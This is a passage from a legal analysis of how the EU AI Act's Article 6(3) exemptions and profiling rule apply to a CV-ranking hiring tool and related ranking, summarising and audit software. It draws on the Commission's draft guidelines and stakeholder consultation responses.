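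The test in recital 53 is whether the tool affects the outcome, not whether it makes hiring worse. A ranking that changes which 50 applications get read affects the outcome even if, as the vendor may argue, recruiters left applications unread long before AI and a ranking is fairer than reading the first 50 to arrive. The case is different when a recruiter reads every file, because each applicant then gets a human assessment. Whether the scores influence her as she reads is a factual question, which the section on human overseers covers. Paragraph 108 rules out condition (d) even when she reads every file.

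### Whether "no material influence" is a test of its own

According to step 3 of the final-decision argument, the absence of material influence is an exemption in itself, so a vendor can skip the four conditions and just show that its ranking doesn't affect who gets the job. The wording of Article 6(3) gives this reading slight support. Under the second subparagraph, the exemption applies "where any of the following conditions is fulfilled". The word "only" does not appear before "where", so a vendor could claim that the four conditions are examples of harmless systems and that others may qualify.

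The European Commission disagrees, and states in paragraph 88 that the conditions are exhaustive. The Act gives good support for this. Article 6(6), as published on the European Commission's page, allows the Commission to add conditions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" of listed systems that pose no significant risk. It would hardly need that power if such systems were already exempt. Article 6(7) requires the Commission to delete a condition where this is necessary to maintain protection. Deleting one would achieve little if providers could still claim the exemption by arguing that their tools had no material influence.

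The drafting history supports the same reading, though less firmly. Digital Watch's account from October 2023 suggests that minimal influence on decisions was then among the criteria for exemption. In the final law, minimal influence appears only in the general sentence above the four lettered conditions. The account is a brief news summary, so its exact wording shouldn't be given much weight.

At least in form, the Commission does not require a tool that meets one of the four conditions to pass a separate test of material influence as well. It says in paragraph 88 that "there is no separate or independent assessment" of risk besides the conditions, and that a system which meets one of them may count as posing no significant risk even though certain risks remain. The WSGR Data Advisor, Wilson Sonsini's blog on data law, likewise says that systems will benefit from an exemption if one of the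 four conditions applies.

But in the same paragraph, the Commission says providers should interpret the conditions narrowly, because the exemption departs from rules that protect fundamental rights. They should also read the conditions in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome. Material influence is therefore not a separate condition, but it can still determine what counts as "narrow" or "preparatory". This may be one reason why Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers anticipate.

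The Commission exempts software that checks whether an applicant is on the official register of lawyers, because it treats the check as a narrow procedural task. A result of "not confirmed" may well end the application, so on a literal reading of recital 53 the software affects the outcome. If material influence were a separate test, the software would probably be high-risk. If it is only an aid to interpreting condition (a), as the Commission reads it, the software can stay exempt. That result is more sensible, because the check is limited and factual and the employer set the requirement. This is a good reason to prefer the Commission's reading, even though paragraph 88 is awkwardly written.

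The CV tool isn't exempt on any of these readings. If the four conditions are decisive, it meets none of them. If the test of material influence were enough on its own, the vendor would have to show that the ranking didn't materially influence decisions even though 450 files were never opened. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), on the law firm blog Data Protection Report, includes the heading "There is NO human-in-the-loop exemption". This is correct as a description of the four conditions, since none of them exempts a tool merely because a person makes the final decision.

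### Appreciable, material and decisive influence

The Commission doesn't keep to one word for the amount of influence that matters. The draft guidelines contain at least five expressions, which do different jobs:

| Expression | Paragraph | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "appreciably influences" | 254 | Whether a recruitment tool evaluates candidates and is therefore on the list |
| "significantly relies" | 258 | Whether a manager's decision about existing staff counts as one the software is used to make |
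| "materially influence" | 75, 76, 88, 90, 105 | How to read the exemptions, and when several modules count as one system |
| "very low" possible impact | 105 | Whether a task is harmless enough to be preparatory |
| "decisive role" | 108 | Why a specific recommendation can't be preparatory |

In ordinary English, an appreciable influence is smaller than a material one, which is smaller than a decisive one. A vendor could accept that its ranking has an appreciable influence, which puts the tool on the list, but deny that the influence is material. Or it could accept that the influence is material but argue that the ranking isn't decisive, so paragraph 108 doesn't apply.

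Neither argument works well. The European Commission says in paragraph 105 that preparatory tasks are exempt because they don't materially influence decisions, so a tool with material influence fails condition (d) even if that influence isn't decisive. Paragraph 108 excludes all specific recommendations from the exemption and gives no method for measuring decisiveness, so "decisive" is best read as the Commission's description of what those recommendations do. Recital 53 leaves almost no room between appreciable and material influence, because its only test is whether the system affects the substance, and therefore the outcome, of the decision.

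The inconsistent wording could still cause trouble for tools with less influence than a ranking. Suppose software highlights the paragraphs of each CV that mention a required skill but gives no score. It may draw the recruiter's attention to some applicants more than others, which is arguably an appreciable influence, but it is unclear whether that influence is material. The Commission would help providers by choosing a single term for the final version. The choice doesn't affect the CV-ranking tool, because a system that determines which 50 of 500 applications a human reads has more influence than any of these terms requires.

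### What a trade association asked the Commission to change

In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), which represents small software developers, asked for several changes that would help vendors of decision-support tools. It wants the Commission to describe listing in Annex III as a "rebuttable presumption", a starting assumption that the provider can disprove. It also wants more examples for each of the four conditions and a simple template for small firms to document their assessment. Its request closest to the final-decision argument is that human involvement that is "genuine and capable of altering the outcome" should support a finding that the tool isn't high-risk.

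It is partly right to call high-risk status a presumption. In 2023 the Council presidency similarly described listed systems as high-risk by default unless they exceptionally pose no significant risk. But a provider can rebut the presumption only by meeting one of the four conditions, and cannot rebut it at all if the tool profiles people. If the final guidelines used the word "presumption" without those limits, vendors would probably think they could argue about risk in general, as Parliament's abandoned text would have allowed.

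The request about human involvement would change much more. Under paragraph 71, a recruiter's work counts only as evidence of what the tool's own task is. ACT's wording would also give weight to the recruiter's power to reach a different result. Almost any ranking tool could meet that standard on paper, and providers of high-risk systems already have to make such a power possible. The vendor would also have to judge, before the first sale, how genuinely its future customers will review the results. The organisations that signed the 2023 statement objected to companies classifying their own products, and ACT's wording would make that classification depend on a guess about customers' staff.

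ACT also suggests "intake triage" as an example of a preparatory task, provided it informs an assessment without making one. Sending an application to the right department is the kind of sorting that condition (a) already covers, but deciding which applications a recruiter should look at first is a ranking, which ACT's proviso would exclude.

In other answers, ACT accepts more of the Commission's position than this suggests. On employment tools, it asks for examples that separate "decision-support that materially influences outcomes" from ordinary workplace software such as scheduling and collaboration tools. This treats influential decision support as high-risk even when a person makes the decision. ACT also asks for changes to Annex III because it considers several entries broad enough to catch tools without material influence, so it presumably doesn't expect the present list to exclude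 those tools. ACT is only one trade association, and its response doesn't show what the industry as a whole wants, but even this response doesn't claim that a human final decision is enough to take a tool out of the high-risk category.

### Why splitting the tool into modules does not help

A vendor that can't exempt the whole tool might try to exempt its parts. It could split the CV tool into one program that turns each CV into a table of skills, jobs and dates, a second that counts how many entries match the job description, and a third that sorts a list of numbers. The recital lists turning text into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and counting and sorting look even more mechanical. The vendor could then argue that it sells three procedural tools and that the recruiter does the rest.

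The European Commission rejects this approach in paragraph 75. When several AI systems are part of a larger one, and their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision", the Commission treats them as a single system for classification. Exemptions that some modules might have had on their own then no longer apply if the whole system influences key aspects of decisions made with its support. The three programs together rank applicants, so they are one ranking tool.

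Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. Freshfields calls this a limited carve-out. The program that turns CVs into tables would qualify if an employer used it only to fill a searchable database, but not if it were the first stage of the ranking tool, because the scores depend on its tables.

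No article of the Act explicitly states this rule on combined systems. The Commission presents it as a way to prevent circumvention, but a court might want a firmer basis, which intended purpose provides. A vendor that builds a parser to supply its own ranking module intends the parser to help rank people, and its technical documentation will show this.

The basis is weaker when different companies make the parts. Suppose one firm sells a general CV parser for databases, and an employer connects it to another firm's ranking software without telling the first firm. The parser now feeds a ranking, so under paragraph 90 it seems to lose its exemption. But its provider had to classify it before the sale, based on its intended use, which was only for databases. The draft doesn't say so clearly, but the sensible answer is that the parser keeps its exemption, the combination is high-risk, and whoever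 intended the combination is responsible for it.

Paragraph 90 needs two other corrections. It cites paragraph 72 for the rule on complex systems, but paragraph 72 is about natural persons, and the Commission apparently means paragraph 75. It also denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", meaning systems that carry out linked actions towards a goal. Taken literally, this would make an otherwise exempt interview scheduler high-risk merely because an AI agent operates it. Paragraph 75 applies to agents only if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, and paragraph 90 should include the same limit.

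## The rule that profiling is always high-risk

The last subparagraph of Article 6(3) can still remove the exemption from a tool that meets one of the four conditions. In the text on the European Commission's page, an Annex III system is "always" high-risk if it profiles natural persons, "notwithstanding" the exemption. The subparagraph has no exception for tools with little influence, and it doesn't mention who makes the decision.

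The rule applies only to systems whose use is already on the Annex III list, because profiling does not put a system there. The Commission's draft gives the example of software that assesses the finances of an owner who backs a company's loan. Although this is an evaluation of a person, the draft places the software outside the credit-scoring entry because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit. The vendor of the CV-ranking tool can't make a similar argument, since recruitment is on the list.

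### The three elements and the CV tool

The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. In paragraph 110 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission divides the definition into three elements, all of which must be present: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and it aims to evaluate personal aspects of a natural person.

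AI systems always meet the first element, according to paragraph 111. The definition covers "any automated form of processing", and the software calculates the scores automatically even if a recruiter then reads the files and does the rest of the hiring manually.

The tool also uses personal data, because a CV consists almost entirely of it. The data remain personal even if the vendor removes names and photographs before scoring, as long as the employer can trace an applicant number back to a person, which it must do to know whom to invite.

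The third element covers analysing or predicting things such as a person's performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The Commission also mentions predictions about people's "ability to perform a task", which is very close to what a suitability score is for. Employers use software to compare CVs with a job description because they want to know which applicants suit the job. That weakens any argument from a vendor that its software only compares two texts and never evaluates a person.

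None of these elements depends on what anyone does with the score. Suppose the recruiter reads all 500 applications, forms her own view of each before looking at the ranking, and disagrees with half of it. The tool may have had no influence on whom she invites, but it is still high-risk because it evaluated 500 people from their personal data. The final-decision argument therefore fails on the text of the Act, regardless of whether the tool influenced her or what happens to the draft guidelines.

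The law firm McCann FitzGerald expects the rule to remove "a substantial proportion" of HR uses from the exemption. Its reason, given to employers in its *Employment Spotlight*, is that most AI systems for recruitment, performance management and task allocation will inevitably evaluate individuals.

The four conditions refer to what a system is "intended" to do, while the profiling rule refers to what it "performs". In paragraph 111, the Commission nevertheless tells providers to ask whether the system is intended to evaluate people. The difference would matter for software sold as a filing tool whose model infers unreliability from gaps in a work history. Under the Act's wording, that tool performs profiling, whatever its vendor intended. This stricter reading seems fair, because a vendor is in a good position to find out what its own software calculates.

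### A proposed change to the definition of personal data

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that information would count as personal data only for an organisation that can reasonably be expected to identify the person. This proposal is separate from the Omnibus that postponed the high-risk rules. Because the AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, narrowing the definition of personal data would also narrow the profiling rule.

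The proposal would probably change nothing for the CV tool, because the employer can identify every applicant. A vendor that runs the tool on its own servers might receive only numbered files and argue that it can't identify anyone, but a detailed work history often identifies a person without a name, and the employer has the list of names. It would also be odd if the same ranking counted as profiling on the employer's computer but not on the vendor's. The proposal could matter more for audit software, where an outside firm analyses coded records and nobody needs to trace a result back to an individual.

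### Sorting that doesn't evaluate a person

The European Commission explains in paragraph 112 that an evaluation must include "a form of prediction, assessment or judgement". Classifying people by age, sex or height therefore isn't necessarily profiling; it depends on the purpose. An employer that groups applicants by age for its annual statistics draws no conclusion about any of them. Software that moves older applicants down the list on the assumption that they will retire soon makes a prediction about each one. It would also create a discrimination problem for the employer.

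Sorting by years of experience is harder to classify. The number is a fact, and an employer may simply want to see the longest careers first. If the software also weighs the relevance of each job, it is assessing the applicants. In its *Consultation Response* (2026), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks, asked the Commission to clarify this kind of case by distinguishing a system that checks an objective prerequisite from one that scores suitability or ranks candidates. The request is reasonable and fits paragraph 112 well.

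A tool can also rank things other than people. In the Commission's example, customs authorities use an AI system to assess which goods are likely to break import rules. It uses information about the businesses connected with the goods, including the container number, route, means of transport and payment method. The Commission doesn't regard this as profiling because the system assesses consignments. But if the system began to score how reliable an individual importer was, it would be evaluating a person, even if customs officers still used the result to choose containers.

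Ranking companies by their balance sheets isn't profiling either, but the answer is less clear for sole traders. The Commission says in paragraph 73 that they are natural persons. Yet in the example that follows, it says that a system scoring the owner of an unincorporated business is not intended to evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. A sole trader's business finances are a large part of that person's economic situation, one of the aspects named in the GDPR definition, so a vendor would be unwise to rely on this example to show that its tool doesn't profile.

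Tenders raise the same difficulty in the employment category. In a footnote to paragraph 250, the Commission says that software for evaluating tenders isn't high-risk merely because a self-employed person might submit one. But the software must not in effect select, exclude or evaluate the person "instead of the proposal". Software that ranks bids for a design contract by price and delivery date is evaluating proposals, but if it also scores each designer's career, it is evaluating designers. The distinction hardly works for bids that consist of little more than a freelancer's CV and daily rate.

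### Software that checks recruiters, teachers and students

The person profiled doesn't have to be the applicant. In the Commission's hiring-audit example, an employer uses software during a recruitment round to check whether it is departing from its earlier hiring patterns. The software also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The Commission accepts that the software could meet condition (c), which covers patterns in past decisions, but denies it the exemption because it profiles the recruiters.

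Two similar tools in the draft can keep the exemption. One audits finished hiring rounds using anonymised CV scores, interview notes and outcomes, so it doesn't process personal data. The other looks for inconsistencies in officials' past decisions on eligibility, without evaluating the officials' performance. A vendor of audit software can therefore avoid the profiling rule by removing the personal data or by not evaluating anyone. Removing the data may be harder, since interview notes contain many details that could identify an applicant.

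The Commission is less careful about profiling in its education examples. It exempts a tool that tracks instructors' grading over time and flags sudden changes, such as when an instructor who has always marked an assignment generously gives one group low grades. That comes close to evaluating the instructor's work. But Recital 53 also uses a teacher's grading pattern as an example, so the legislators must have thought that some tools of this kind don't profile, presumably because they examine the grades and not the teacher.

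The Commission's exam-supervision example, discussed under condition (b), is a clearer mistake. The tool judges a student's behaviour from keystrokes and mouse movements, so it meets all three elements of profiling. The last subparagraph of Article 6(3) would make it high-risk even if it met condition (b), yet the Commission exempts it without mentioning profiling. A vendor that copied this reasoning would be relying on an example that contradicts the Act.

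### The objection that the rule catches harmless tools

AFME objects that "not all profiling has the same impact on the individual's rights". Its examples of harmless profiling are labels that predict whether someone will be interested in an advertisement or will prefer digital contact to the telephone. AFME asks the Commission to count profiling only where it materially influences an individual decision within an Annex III use. It adds that the Court of Justice distinguished between types of profiling in C-634/21, a case on credit scoring.

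The objection has some force. The Commission exempts software that schedules job interviews. Suppose a vendor adds a feature that predicts whether each applicant prefers email or telephone. The software now evaluates personal preferences, so on a literal reading of the rule it is always high-risk, although the prediction does not affect who gets the job.

But AFME's solution would make the rule almost redundant, because a tool that materially influences decisions already fails the test in the first subparagraph of Article 6(3), or at least the Commission's reading of the four conditions. "Always" would also be a strange word to use in a rule limited to those cases. The court case doesn't help AFME much either, because it concerned when a credit score counts as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, whereas the AI Act borrows only the GDPR's definition of profiling in Article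 4(4).

The Commission also lacks the power to change the profiling rule. Its power to amend Article 6(3) covers only the four conditions in the second subparagraph. That rule is in the third, so changing it would take new legislation.

Part of AFME's concern is unnecessary. In its response, AFME treats processing personal financial data as profiling in itself and asks for an assurance that tools which only extract or check such data can be exempt. Under paragraph 112, these tools don't profile, because they make no judgement about the person.

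The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to businesses, objects to the Commission's treatment of background checks. In its response to the consultation (2026), BSA argues that high-risk status for these tools "creates bad incentives, because of their important security function". The software in the Commission's example combines official records, social media history and, where the law allows, credit data into a risk score for each applicant. Security may be a good reason to run such a check, and high-risk status doesn't prohibit it, but the check still evaluates the applicant's reliability.

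BSA also wants the Commission to treat software as performing a narrow procedural task when it classifies whether applicants have the required experience, provided a recruiter sets the criteria beforehand and reviews the results. Even if the Commission agreed, the profiling rule would still apply to some of this software, because deciding whether experience in a related field is good enough requires assessing the applicant. Checking whether an applicant has held a post for five years may be purely factual.

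The reply to these objections is that evaluating people is itself the risk the Act is aimed at. In recital 57, which the Commission quotes in paragraph 237, the legislators justify listing employment systems partly on the ground that these systems may "perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination" and undermine data protection and privacy. Software can do both while a person makes every final decision. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights organisation, makes a related argument that isn't specifically about profiling. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, CDT Europe wants systems that materially influence decisions to stay high-risk even where one of the four conditions appears to be met, and it warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

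The reply is convincing for suitability scores but much less so for the scheduling tool that guesses who prefers email. A rule with no threshold will classify a few tools like that as high-risk, but a vendor can apply it before the first sale without predicting how its customers' recruiters will behave.

### Tools that rank without profiling

The Commission makes surprisingly little use of the rule in its own hiring examples. It describes nine recruitment tools as high-risk, but it cites profiling as the reason for refusing an exemption only for the background check. For seven of the others it relies on the tool's effect on selection or access to work, and in the example about apprentices it refers to the nature of the tool's tasks. Yet most of these tools evaluate people from their data. One labels applicants "high fit" or "low fit", and another measures the eyesight and reaction speed of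 pilots. The Commission states in paragraph 250 that job advertising based on profiling is always high-risk, but for a system that targets advertisements using people's browsing patterns, it relies on material influence instead.

The tools in these examples may still be profiling people, since a system can fail to qualify for an exemption for more than one reason. But the examples may encourage vendors to argue about how much their tools influence decisions, even when profiling already rules out an exemption. The Commission could prevent this by mentioning profiling in every example where it occurs.

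Influence does matter for a tool that ranks without profiling. Suppose an employer receives 500 applications by email in various formats, and its software reads the dates and lists the applications in order of arrival. The recruiter again opens only the first 50. The profiling rule doesn't apply because the software hasn't evaluated any applicants, and the vendor can make a good case that sorting by date is a narrow procedural task. But the order still determines which 450 applications go unread. Under the Commission's reading of Article 6(3), which includes no separate test of influence, the tool is probably exempt because it meets condition (a). CDT Europe's position could lead to the opposite result.

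## Which ranking and sorting tools fall inside and outside the category

The European Commission classifies dozens of products in its draft guidelines, and for many of them it describes what a person does with the output. Comparing these examples shows whether a human decision ever changes the classification. In the tables below, "exempt" means exempt under Article 6(3), and "outside" means the use isn't on the Annex III list.

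### Twelve hiring tools

Ten of these tools are on the European Commission's employment page, and the two job-description generators are in the full draft.

| What the tool produces | What the human does | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, fit labels and a "top 5" from CVs | Recruiters may override or supplement the results | High-risk | The ranking is a primary input for the decision |
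| A ranking of jobseekers for each vacancy at an employment agency | Caseworkers with many applications may rely on it heavily | High-risk | It affects whom the agency refers to employers |
| A score for each applicant's test answers, and a ranking | The Commission mentions no reviewer | High-risk | The tool does the core of the evaluation |
| A ranking of self-employed service providers on a platform | Consumers choose from the providers they see | High-risk | It shapes access to future work |
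| A risk score or label from a background check | Staff review is "formally" part of the process | High-risk | It heavily influences who advances, and it profiles applicants |
| "Confirmed" or "not confirmed" for a professional licence | HR or legal staff follow up any problems | Exempt under (a) | The result is purely factual |
| A searchable database of CVs | Recruiters search it | Exempt; the Commission cites (d) | The function is limited and has no material impact on selection |
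| Proposed interview times | Applicants say when they are free | Exempt under (a) | The task is purely logistical |
| Possible bias or inconsistency in past hiring, from anonymised data | People have already finished their assessments | Exempt under (c) | The tool looks only at the past and evaluates nobody |
| A ranking of vacancies for a candidate's own use | The candidate decides where to apply | Outside | The candidate runs the tool, beyond the employer's control |
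| A job description based on a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | The recruiter sets the requirements first | Exempt under (a) | It has little influence on the application process |
| A job description with qualifications the tool has chosen | The recruiter only describes the job in general terms | High-risk | The tool decides what applicants will need |

The Commission classifies both the job-matching tool and the background-check tool as high-risk, although recruiters using the first have real discretion and staff reviewing the second's results have little in practice. If a human decision could take a tool out of the category, the two should be classified differently. The Commission often mentions how heavily people rely on a tool's output, but a vendor could not take either tool out of the category by arguing that its customers rely on it less, because both tools profile applicants.

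The platform for self-employed people is the Commission's boldest hiring example, because most people wouldn't describe a consumer choosing a plumber as recruitment. The reading has a basis in the text, since point 4(a) also covers "selection" and the heading of point 4 includes access to self-employment. A platform could still object that its customers are buying a service, not selecting a worker.

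The employment agency's system also suggests vacancies to jobseekers, which the Commission counts as a reason to classify it as high-risk. A candidate's own job-search tool produces much the same list but is outside Annex III. They differ in who controls the tool, which matters because an agency can keep a vacancy from a jobseeker who would have wanted it. Commercial job boards are harder to classify. The candidate starts the search, but employers may pay for a better position in the results, which begins to look like targeted job advertising, another use listed in point 4(a).

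The mismatched citation of point (d) for the CV database doesn't change the result, because the European Commission accepts in paragraph 104 that a procedural task done before the assessment can meet both points (a) and (d).

### The two job-description generators

The European Commission notes in a footnote that the qualifications set in a job description may strongly affect which applicants succeed, and that basing them on past recruitment patterns can increase the risk of discrimination.

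The exempt generator only turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into text, while the high-risk one works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the job. The Commission also treats a generator as high-risk if it compares CVs with the job description it wrote and recommends suitable candidates, which makes it a CV-ranking tool as well.

The profiling rule doesn't apply to a generator that only chooses the qualifications for a job advert, because it never processes an applicant's data. Suppose a recruiter asks for an advert for an office manager and the software adds a university degree to the requirements. People without degrees may not apply, and no ranking will include anyone who doesn't apply. The recruiter could delete the requirement before publishing the advert, but the Commission doesn't discuss whether that would matter.

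The vendor of this generator has a better argument than the vendor of the CV-ranking tool. It can say that the software only prepares a draft for a person to edit, and that the draft can't be an evaluation "of the case", as paragraph 108 puts it, because there is no case yet. But choosing the requirements for a job is a judgement that obviously affects who can get it. The Commission's conclusion is sensible, but it depends on a broad view of material influence, which a court might reject if the recruiter had to approve each requirement.

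Ropes & Gray's general answer that tools for drafting job adverts aren't high-risk therefore fits the generator that works from a recruiter's list. It is less safe to rely on that answer when an employer asks a chatbot to decide what the job requires.

### Rankings in other areas

The credit, benefits and emergency examples below also appear on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page.

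| Area | What the tool produces | What the human does | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | A recommended course level for each new student | Teachers accept or override it | High-risk | A wrong level can harm the student's opportunities |
| Credit | A credit score based on income and payment behaviour | A lender uses it when deciding on a loan | High-risk | Annex III lists credit scoring itself |
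| Public benefits | An order of priority for social housing | The tool may influence or replace a human decision | High-risk | It directly affects access to housing |
| Emergency calls | An alert that a waiting call may be life-threatening | The call-taker decides whether to give it priority | High-risk | The tool evaluates and classifies calls |
| Visas | A ranking of applicants by predicted risk of overstaying | The Commission doesn't say who decides | High-risk | The ranking leads to stricter treatment for some groups |

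A human decision changes none of these results. The European Commission states in paragraph 229 that teachers and other staff have ultimate responsibility and may override education software using their knowledge of the student. It still wants these systems classed as high-risk because a badly designed one could misclassify students. Another of its education examples, a tool that matches people to apprenticeship programmes, can't be exempt because it profiles them.

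In credit scoring, who makes the final decision matters little to whether the system is high-risk. A credit agency may produce the score and pass it to a bank, a landlord or a telephone company, which then makes its own decision. The European Commission says that the company using the AI system need not be the one deciding. Annex III supports this, because the entry covers systems that establish a person's credit score and doesn't mention the loan decision.

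The European Commission addresses the final-decision argument most directly in its chapter on migration. It classes lie detectors and similar tools as high-risk "even where a human makes the final decision", because officials may rely on them too much (paragraph 389). In an example about border checks, software detects that a named traveller's journey took unusually long and refers that person for further screening. The software is also high-risk, even if a human performs the final assessment.

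The benefits chapter compares two chatbots that help a case handler decide on an application for care or healthcare benefits. The first answers factual questions, such as how old the applicant is, and is exempt. The second is high-risk because it answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility, even though the case handler "remain[s] responsible for the final decision". The case handler has the same power in both examples, so the difference in classification must come from the kind of question each chatbot answers.

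The Commission treats one chatbot as exempt partly because a case handler must review the information. Human review therefore has some weight, as paragraph 71 allows, but the case handler's responsibility for the decision isn't enough to exempt the chatbot that gives legal answers.

### Two wildfire tools

The European Commission's emergency services example best supports a vendor's argument that human confirmation helps keep a tool out of the high-risk category. The Commission exempts a system that interprets weather data before a likely fire or flood and helps the authorities prepare their priorities, such as where to station firefighters in advance. It calls this a preparatory task "that will be evaluated and confirmed by human analysts and the competent commander".

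A similar wildfire system is high-risk. It predicts how a fire will develop and either sends out the emergency services automatically or clearly recommends where staff should go. The Commission adds that the system supports staff and doesn't replace human decision-making. People may therefore decide in both examples, but this system is high-risk because it recommends or triggers a specific response.

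The difference between the two examples is small. A map that shows which districts face the greatest danger is close to a recommendation about where to put the fire engines. If the final guidelines keep both examples, the Commission should explain how specific the exempt system's output may be.

The weather example does little to help a vendor of CV software, because the system in it interprets conditions in a forest or river valley, whereas a CV tool evaluates individual job applicants.

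### When the affected person makes the decision

Human choice does seem to matter when the recommendation is about the person choosing. According to the European Commission, Annex III does not cover a food-delivery platform's tool that tells couriers where demand is likely to be high. Couriers may ignore the suggestions without a penalty or reduced access to later work, and the platform keeps no specific record of who followed them. The Commission takes a similar view of software that recommends university programmes to school pupils, because the software only informs their own choice.

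The vendor of the CV tool can't rely on these examples, because a recruiter's freedom to ignore the ranking does not protect an applicant in 430th place, who can't see the ranking or override it. The conclusion about the courier example would also change if the platform started rewarding couriers for following its suggestions, because the suggestions would then no longer be optional in practice.

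Adding a human decision doesn't exempt the CV tool, so its vendor would have to change what the tool produces. The three redesigns below each remove the ranking in a different way. Each has a fairly close parallel in the draft, but some versions of each could still be high-risk.

### Redesign one: an unranked, searchable database

This version is very likely exempt. The software extracts jobs, dates and qualifications from the 500 CVs and stores them in a database, as in the Commission's example. Suppose the recruiter searches for applicants with a forklift licence and gets 60 names in alphabetical order. She doesn't open the other 440 CVs, almost as many as with the ranking tool, but here she chose the criterion herself and the software showed her everyone whose CV met it.

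The main doubt comes from another of the European Commission's hiring examples, in which a recruitment agency uses a tool to search social media, job boards and its own CV databases. Recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience, and the tool shortlists matching profiles. The Commission classifies this tool as high-risk, even though recruiters set the criteria beforehand.

The Commission doesn't explain how a shortlist differs from a list of search results. The most plausible distinction is that the sourcing tool determines who is a match from varied and often unstructured material, whereas the database only returns entries that contain a recorded fact. If so, the exemption depends heavily on how the search works. Many search engines put the most relevant results first, and a database that did this with applicants would again be a ranking tool.

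Whether a tool falls inside the category also depends on what its database contains. An entry such as "team leader, 2019 to 2023" records what the applicant wrote, but software that reads the same CV and enters "strong leadership skills" has evaluated the applicant. The European Commission includes "competence profiles that condition shortlisting" among the outputs that bring a tool within point 4(a), and creating such a profile would probably also count as profiling.

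If the vendor left the AI part as a database and added an ordinary formula that counts matching qualifications and sorts the applicants, the tool would probably still be high-risk. In a migration example, the Commission describes a system that combines AI statistics about groups of travellers with a rule-based, non-AI program and applies them to named people. Neither part is high-risk alone, but the combination is, because its purpose is to assess individuals. An AI parser that feeds a simple sorting formula serves the same purpose as the original CV tool.

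The Commission's database example doesn't discuss extraction errors, though they can affect the outcome for an applicant. If the parser misreads a CV and leaves out the forklift licence, that applicant disappears from the search and the recruiter has no reason to look for the missing file. It would be odd if every such error made the database high-risk, since the conditions depend on the task the vendor intends. The vendor could reduce the problem by marking CVs that the software couldn't read reliably.

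### Redesign two: a consistency check after recruiters have scored everyone

In this version, recruiters read and score all 500 applications before the software runs. At three minutes per CV, that takes 25 hours, so the vendor gives up most of what made the ranking tool attractive. The software then looks for inconsistencies in the scores. Whether it is exempt depends on what kind of inconsistency it looks for:

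- **A contradiction in one file.** A recruiter notes that an applicant has no driving licence but awards full marks for having one. Software that points this out is probably exempt under condition (b), since the European Commission gives flagging errors or contradictions in finished human work as an example of improving it.
- **A departure from earlier scoring.** The recruiters gave five years' experience six points last month and three points today. This fits condition (c), provided that a person properly reviews the difference. The Commission also expects the software to give information about the discrepancy as well as flagging it.
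- **Different scores for similar applicants.** The software reports that two applicants are equally well qualified, although one received a much lower score. To find this, it has to assess both of them from their CVs, so it probably profiles them and is high-risk.

The same software could also evaluate the recruiters. Reporting that a recruiter's scores have changed since last month describes a pattern in her decisions, but reporting that she is careless or biased would profile her.

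Anonymising the data avoids these problems for the exempt audit tool, which examines finished hiring rounds. It isn't practical for a check during a live round, because the recruiter must be able to identify an application to correct its score.

It is also unclear whether the human assessment is complete. Paragraph 100 requires "all necessary steps in the evaluation process" to have taken place before the software compares anything. The recruiters have finished scoring the CVs, but they haven't interviewed anyone, and the employer hasn't chosen whom to hire. The Commission should say whether finishing one stage is enough. Its example about profiling recruiters suggests that one stage is enough, because the software in that example runs before recruitment ends and the Commission still accepts that it could meet condition (c).

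A simpler tool could average the recruiters' scores and sort the applicants by the result. The European Commission exempts a comparable tool in education, which calculates a student's average from a teacher's marks and their fixed weights. That example is a better guide here than paragraph 93, which excludes rankings from condition (a). The sorted list is still a ranking, but all the judgement in it comes from people who have read the files. An ordinary spreadsheet can do the same calculation and sorting, and it probably isn't an AI system.

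### Redesign three: a summary of each CV without a score

A tool that writes neutral summaries of CVs is probably exempt from the high-risk category if the recruiter also checks the CVs. The closest parallel is a system on the European Commission's page that summarises medical reports for a case handler who grants or denies healthcare benefits. The Commission exempts it because it only summarises the information and the case handler "must review the relevant information in the reports" before deciding.

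That duty is a problem for CV summaries, because employers would buy them to avoid reading CVs. If the recruiter reads 500 summaries and then opens 50 CVs, she rejects 450 people based on their summaries alone. This is still better for applicants than the original ranking, since a human has read something about each of them. But it differs from the medical example, so the vendor couldn't safely rely on that example unless its instructions required the recruiter to check the CV before rejecting anyone.

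Other examples in the draft are less strict. The Commission exempts software that transcribes and summarises a conversation with a benefits applicant if the case handler was present and "is able to check" the summary. It also exempts neutral summaries of asylum interviews, without mentioning whether anyone compares them with the original. The draft therefore contains three approaches to checking a summary, and a vendor can't tell which one applies to CVs. The medical example is the safest guide, because a CV summary also condenses a document that the recruiter may never have seen.

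The asylum example is a better guide to what a neutral summary may contain. The software may not suggest an outcome, add anything the applicant didn't say, assess credibility or connect the statements to the legal rules. In hiring, the job requirements take the place of the legal rules. "Managed a team of 12" would be acceptable if that is in the CV. "Experienced leader" adds a judgement, and "meets four of the six requirements" scores the candidate against the job requirements.

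Even if a summary contains no such phrases, the software has to leave out most of a four-page CV to reduce it to five lines, and deciding what a recruiter needs to know is close to deciding what counts in the applicant's favour. A vendor could limit this problem with a fixed template, such as the last three jobs, the highest qualification and the languages spoken. If the software instead picks whatever seems most relevant to the vacancy, it starts to evaluate the applicant and is unlikely to stay exempt just because it doesn't assign a number.

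## Why data protection law gives human involvement a different effect

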